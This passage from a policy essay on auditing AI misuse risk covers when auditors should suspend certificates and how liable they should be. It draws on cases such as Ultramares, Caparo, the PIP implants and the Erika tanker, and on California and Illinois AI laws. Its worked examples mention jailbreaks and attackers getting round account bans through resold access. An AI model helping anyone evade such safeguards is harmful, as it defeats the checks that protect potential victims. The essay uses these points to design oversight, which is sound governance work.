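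| Withdrawal | Stolen weights, if the claim covers them; a best estimate above L that the developer cannot correct within 30 days; deliberate concealment | At once, with published reasons |

A private auditor can suspend its opinion but cannot switch off the model, as the developer or a regulator with the legal power can. Buyers and regulators should decide in advance what they will do when an opinion is suspended. A hospital might let its staff keep using the model, since its patients would be no safer if it stopped. A regulator might order the developer to restrict biological questions to verified users until the repair is ready. CNAS likewise lists identity checks as a step short of cutting off the public.

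Under these triggers, the Fable 5 jailbreak would have called for a review if Anthropic's account was right. If the government knew of a technique that could guide complete attacks, a suspension would have been justified on the first day. The auditor would have had to find out which was true and say so publicly.

If strict triggers lead the auditor to suspend an opinion every few weeks over minor matters, buyers will learn to ignore the notices. Strict triggers might also lead developers to discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks. To avoid this, the contract should penalise late repairs and missed reports, but not the discovery of a jailbreak itself. The auditor should lift a suspension only after new testers have attacked the repaired system.

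### Evidence from real attacks

An auditor would like to check its estimate against what criminals actually do. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency reported a sharp rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers might have run open models, and others might have bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers.

Such a report would be evidence that AI misuse was increasing, but investigators could trace hardly any of that misuse to a particular model. Nobody keeps central records of what people do with an open model on their own computers. A reseller's customers may all appear in the developer's logs as one paying user, and one attack may involve several models. Victims usually see only the break-in. Some of the increase may also be due to investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

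If the number of attacks stayed the same before, during and after Fable 5's nineteen days offline, that would not show that the model had been harmless. Attackers could have switched to another model, and some would still have been using what they had learned from Fable 5 in its first three days.

Even with perfect attribution, a developer that points to six months without a rare disaster has shown almost nothing about whether its safeguards work. In the worked example, if Model A's safeguards were useless, the expected rate would be 0.05 successful biological attacks a year, or one every twenty years. The chance of seeing none during a six-month certificate would still be about 97.5%.

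Incident reports are more useful for checking the assumptions behind the estimate. For example, the resale of access can reduce how long account bans delay an attacker. In the earlier illustration, replacing six banned accounts at five hours each took up 30 of the attacker's 50 hours. If a reseller can supply a new account in ten minutes, the total falls to 21 hours. An auditor who had relied on the five-hour figure should open a review as soon as such a market appears, buy a few accounts to measure the real delay, and suspend the opinion if the risk, recalculated with the corrected evasion time, is no longer below L.

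## Making the auditor liable

An auditor can suspend its opinion once it discovers a mistake, but by then somebody may have used the model to hurt people. Three groups might want compensation from a careless auditor: the developer that paid for the audit, buyers who relied on the certificate, and victims who had probably never heard of the auditor. Courts have heard similar claims against accountants, medical device inspectors and the societies that certify ships, and have reached different conclusions.

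### Accountants

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) concerned an audit of Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer, by the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. The auditors certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of more than $1 million, and supplied 32 copies because they knew Stern would show them to lenders. Stern was insolvent, and its accounts included about $700,000 in invented customer debts that the auditors had missed. Ultramares, which had lent Stern money, sued the auditors.

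New York's highest court held that the auditors were not liable to the lender, Ultramares, for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The client could still sue the auditors for careless work, and Ultramares could still try to prove fraud, which includes certifying accounts without genuinely believing they are accurate.

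*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) concerned Touche Ross's audit of Fidelity, an electrical goods company that British law required to be audited every year. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo, which bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over, alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty even if this was true, because the audit existed to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide which shares to buy.

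*Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) matters most for AI, because it is California law and several leading developers are based in California. Arthur Young had given a clean opinion on the 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, which showed a profit of $69,000. An expert for the investors found that the company had lost about $3 million, and Osborne went bankrupt in 1983. A jury awarded the investors $4.3 million, but the California Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, but that other people can sue over a careless misstatement if they relied on it in a transaction the auditor meant to influence. The court reasoned that investors can make their own enquiries, and that wider liability might make audits scarcer without making them better.

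A misuse certificate is meant for others to rely on, so the obstacle to liability in *Caparo* need not arise. A hospital named in the certificate as an intended reader could probably sue the auditor under *Bily* if it bought the model because of a careless opinion and lost money.

These three cases concern only financial losses, and courts are more willing to compensate physical injury. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, allegedly overlooking a propeller that did not match its gearbox. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in the crash, whether or not the passenger had read the certificate. Many American courts apply a similar rule to people who undertake safety work that others depend on.

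### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland (not the company that certified the dam at Brumadinho) had agreed to assess PIP's quality system so that the implants could be sold in the EU. It visited the factory by appointment, and PIP hid the fraud. PIP went bankrupt and could not compensate the women who had received the implants, as AP reported, so they sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

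One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. According to Brick Court Chambers, she argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The law firm Bristows notes that the court also found no direct or unrestricted right for patients to claim under the EU directive, which left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed her claim.

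French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay about $6.5 million, but an appeal court overturned that order in 2015. In October 2018 France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, ruled that TÜV's obligations included checking the implants and sent the case back for another hearing, Reuters reported. In a separate case, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*, the Toulon court had ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants in 14 countries, which comes to €60 million.

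In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the certifier TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women over faulty breast implants (The Irish Times, *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants*). Other appeal courts decided differently that year (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). The Court of Cassation ruled again in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (*Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025), its position is that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the facts, that might have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites both rulings.

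Women with the same implants could therefore win their lawsuits in France and lose them in Germany. Much of the dispute was about what TÜV had to check, which the directive had left vague. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI auditor's contract could similarly require unannounced tests of every route of access. If the auditor skipped them, a court would not have to work out whether a careful auditor would have run them.

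### Ships

A classification society inspects ships against technical rules, and owners need its certificate to get insurance and cargo. After the cruise ship *Sundancer* sank in 1984, its owner sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) for $264 million, alleging that ABS had certified a defective ship. ABS had charged a fee of $85,000. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1993, holding that the owner was responsible for keeping its ship safe and could not treat the certificate as a guarantee.

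Outsiders have done little better in English and American courts. In 1986 a surveyor from a Japanese classification society examined the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship with a cracked hull, and recommended permanent repairs. After the owner objected, the surveyor let the ship sail with temporary ones. The welds failed, and the ship sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The cargo owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability the law limited, and sued the society for the rest. In 1995 the House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty. Cargo owners and shipowners already divided the risk through international rules and insurance, and the judges feared that another layer of insurance would upset this arrangement.

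After the tanker *Prestige* polluted the Spanish coast in 2002, Spain sued ABS in New York for at least $1 billion. Spain lost in 2012 because it could not show that ABS had been reckless. That same year, the French Court of Cassation upheld the criminal conviction and civil liability of the Italian society RINA over the tanker *Erika*, which polluted the coast of Brittany in 1999. RINA had carelessly renewed the badly corroded ship's certificate. It shared liability for about €200 million with the oil company Total and the people who owned and managed the tanker.

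The court's reason for rejecting the cargo owners' claim applies only weakly to AI. Someone whose relative dies in an AI-assisted attack had no contract with the developer and no chance to bargain over the risk. AI also has no international system of limited liability and insurance that a claim against the auditor would disrupt.

### When a criminal causes the harm

In each of these cases, the certifier's client or its product caused the loss. In a misuse case, the attacker causes it and may have no contact with the auditor or the developer. An independent crime often ends the liability of people whose earlier carelessness contributed to the loss. But courts make an exception when the purpose of the breached duty was to prevent that kind of crime, and safeguards against misuse have that purpose.

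Proving causation is a greater obstacle. Suppose Model A's auditor carelessly overlooks a jailbreak, so evasion takes one day per assisted day instead of the certified three. In the worked example, expected deaths from all attacks rise from 12.5 to 25 a year. If an attack then succeeds, there is a 50% chance that it would have succeeded anyway. Civil courts usually require victims to show that the mistake more likely than not caused their harm, and 50% falls just short. Under that standard no victim would win, even though the mistake doubled expected deaths.

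The result also depends on what the developer would have done if it had known. If it would have withdrawn the model, the right comparison is with the 10 deaths expected without AI. The chance that the mistake made the difference is then 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, and the victims would win. They might need the developer's internal messages to prove that it would have withdrawn the model.

Courts could avoid such all-or-nothing results by awarding a share of the loss, here 50% or 60%. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a similar approach for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not identify which manufacturer's pills had caused their injuries, so each manufacturer was liable according to its share of the market. A legislature could adopt proportional awards for AI misuse, but the proportions would be based on the same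 uncertain estimates as the safety case.

Victims would also have to show that the auditor had been careless. A successful attack would not prove this, because Model A's certificate already includes an estimate of 2.5 expected added deaths a year. Victims would need evidence that, for example, the auditor never tested the API or ignored a reported jailbreak. If a state's laboratory carried out the attack, the auditor could also reply that the certificate expressly excluded states from its opinion.

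### An auditor with too little to lose

Even a certain defeat in court does not deter an auditor much if the damages are far beyond its means. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose that an auditor has $20 million in assets, and that a catastrophe would cause $10 billion of damage. Another $1 million of testing would lower the chance that the auditor misses the fatal flaw from 0.1% to 0.05%. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so the testing is clearly worthwhile for society. The auditor's own saving depends on how much it can lose:

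| Most that the auditor or its insurer can pay | Expected saving from $1 million of extra testing |
|---|---|
| $20 million | $10,000 |
| $500 million | $250,000 |
| $2 billion | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $5 million |

An auditor that considered only money would skip the testing unless it stood to lose at least $2 billion. Insurance for $500 million would help victims but would still give the auditor too little incentive to test, even if the insurer reduced the premium by the full $250,000. If victims won only one case in ten, each saving from testing would fall by a further 90%.

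Smaller, more frequent penalties avoid this problem. Suppose an inspectorate plants one weakness in every audit, and the extra testing lowers the auditor's chance of missing it from 60% to 10%. With a $3 million penalty for each miss, the testing would save the auditor an expected $1.5 million per audit, which is more than it costs. An auditor with $20 million could pay such a penalty, and the inspectorate could impose it before any deaths occurred.

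### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | When the auditor pays or loses its position | Main weakness for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a cap | A victim proves careless work and causation | Victims of a large attack recover only part of their loss |
| Strict liability | The attack is one the certificate covered, even if the auditor was careful | The auditor becomes the developer's insurer |
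| Compulsory insurance | It pays a premium, which may rise after poor work | Insurers have few past losses from which to set a price |
| Professional sanctions | An inspector finds bad work, with or without an attack | Victims receive nothing |
| Public licensing | A regulator refuses or revokes its licence | The regulator may be slow, and victims can seldom sue it |
| Penalties for false statements | It misstates what it did or what it believes | Honest incompetence goes unpunished |

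Germany's cap on auditors' liability offers a model. An auditor of a listed company has to pay at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, but there is no limit for gross negligence. The cap for auditors of AI misuse risk would have to be much higher, since €16 million would compensate the families of very few victims.

Strict liability would be unworkable for auditors charging ordinary fees. The auditor expects 1.25 added deaths during the six months that Model A's certificate runs. If compensation were $10 million per death, the auditor would have to charge $12.5 million to cover this risk, on top of the cost of the work. The developer is a better candidate for strict liability because it earns the revenue from the model and can change the safeguards.

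Compulsory insurance works best with a limit on what each insurer must pay. American nuclear operators each buy $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a pool that brings the total cover to about $16 billion. AI developers could fund a similar pool for losses beyond what the auditor's insurance and the responsible developer can pay. But insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly settle insurers' outstanding requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to government to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

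California has just adopted professional sanctions for AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a law that bars unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits from 2029. Registered auditors who break its rules can lose their registration, and the state can refer them to the attorney general. The companion law, SB 813, defines these audits as checks of controls needed to comply with state law. If the registry uses that definition, the registration rules might not cover voluntary certificates that misuse risk is below a limit.

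Licensing the auditors or the models would give a public body more control but could leave victims with nobody to sue. After a fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed more than 120 people in 1973, relatives and the airline sued the US government because the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft's design. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims in 1984, holding that the agency's decision to spot-check manufacturers' work was a policy choice for which the government could not be sued. Victims of an attack involving a model that CAISI had approved might face the same defence.

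Penalties for false statements work well for the factual parts of a certificate. If the auditor reports 6,000 hours of red-team work and its payroll records show 600, a prosecutor can prove the lie without estimating how many deaths it caused. An auditor's claim to be "95% confident" is harder to disprove, though prosecutors could use emails in which the lead auditor privately said 60%.

### Shielding certified developers

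Some legislators have proposed using certification to reduce the developer's liability. Senator Jerry McNerney's original SB 813 would have let private organisations designated by California's attorney general certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that anyone sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The defence would have protected both the developer of a certified model and a company that deployed it, even if the company had noticed a danger and carried on.

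Supporters wanted standards that experts could update faster than a government agency could. A shield would give developers a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme and meet those standards. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill as predictable and less likely than heavy regulation to stifle innovation, but urged caution over who does the certifying. Without protection, developers may also prefer less thorough audits, because the findings could become evidence in lawsuits, as the law firm Cooley warns them.

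Opponents replied that a certified developer would have little reason to keep looking for dangers. The committee expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to win clients, since the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a liability shield was unnecessary because a developer can already tell a court that it followed good standards.

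Shielding certified developers from liability also makes lenient auditors more valuable to them. If a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages without a certificate and nothing with one, an undeserved certificate is worth up to $50 million to it. A certificate that shows only that the estimated risk is below a limit would also be a poor reason to deny victims compensation, since some people are still expected to be harmed at that level of risk.

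McNerney soon agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers no special protection from liability. Certification is voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to set the requirements for designating certifiers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A court can therefore give a thorough certificate more weight than a superficial one.

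The idea resurfaced in Illinois as SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability when their models contribute to incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage, unless the developers acted intentionally or recklessly. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill requires safety protocols and reports, but a developer could satisfy its requirements by agreeing to follow EU rules, according to BillTrack50. That would be a weaker condition than an independent audit. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

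In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would instead give auditors immunity. In California, by contrast, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for a framework that exposes auditors to "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Developers have their own reason to want auditors held liable, since a careless audit could leak their secrets or wrongly criticise their product.

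### What Illinois leaves open

The Illinois audit law expressly bars victims from suing a developer for violating the law. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that New York's law has the same express bar and California's has none. But the Illinois law also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a victim can still sue for ordinary negligence and could try to use a published audit report as evidence.

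The Act does not specify whether the auditor owes anything to victims or to people who rely on its report. It does not cap the auditor's liability, grant immunity, or require insurance. Its ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies only to developers, even though the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. Illinois courts would have to fill these gaps from general law, case by case. They may also lack evidence, because the developer can stop the auditor from keeping copies of what it saw. A legislature could easily fix this by requiring a neutral third party to store a sealed copy of the audit file for ten years.

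### How heavy the liability should be

People who favour light liability fear that heavy liability would leave no auditors. The work is new, few firms can do it, and liability for one attack could bankrupt any of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, no firm took its place among the largest accounting firms. Auditors that stayed in business could protect themselves by writing claims that exclude most attackers, or by giving no opinion unless the evidence was overwhelming. Buyers would then learn almost nothing from the audits they paid for.

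Those who favour heavy liability point out that an auditor always stands to gain the next contract by approving. If it faces no penalty for a wrong approval, approving is the profitable choice. The threat of being struck off was not enough to keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

TÜV Rheinland still certifies products and RINA still classifies ships after facing large claims, which weakens the prediction that liability would drive all auditors out of the market. But both are big companies with many other sources of income. A specialist AI auditor with forty employees would be much easier to bankrupt, and the developers it audits could not quickly replace it.

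Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, without creating a gap in liability. This is sensible once best practice exists. Until then, the protection would have to depend on the auditor meeting specific duties in the contract, such as testing every route of access, recording every objection and repeating the developer's key tests. An auditor that had done all this would not be liable for missing a jailbreak that nobody knew about.

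An auditor that had neglected these duties would be liable to people physically harmed by the kind of attack the certificate covers, even if they had never read the certificate. Buyers could recover financial losses if the auditor wrote in the certificate that they could rely on it. The auditor would have to carry insurance, perhaps $500 million for the most capable models, and its liability for ordinary negligence would be capped at the insured amount. No cap would apply to recklessness or to a statement the auditor knew was false. The developer would remain liable for its own conduct, and the industry pool would cover what the developer could not pay.

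Repeated checks and affordable penalties would still have to provide most of the deterrence, since even $500 million is a quarter of what the example requires. Developers would bear the cost through higher audit fees. If no insurer would cover a particular auditor at a price a developer would pay, that would be a useful warning about the auditor, the model or both.
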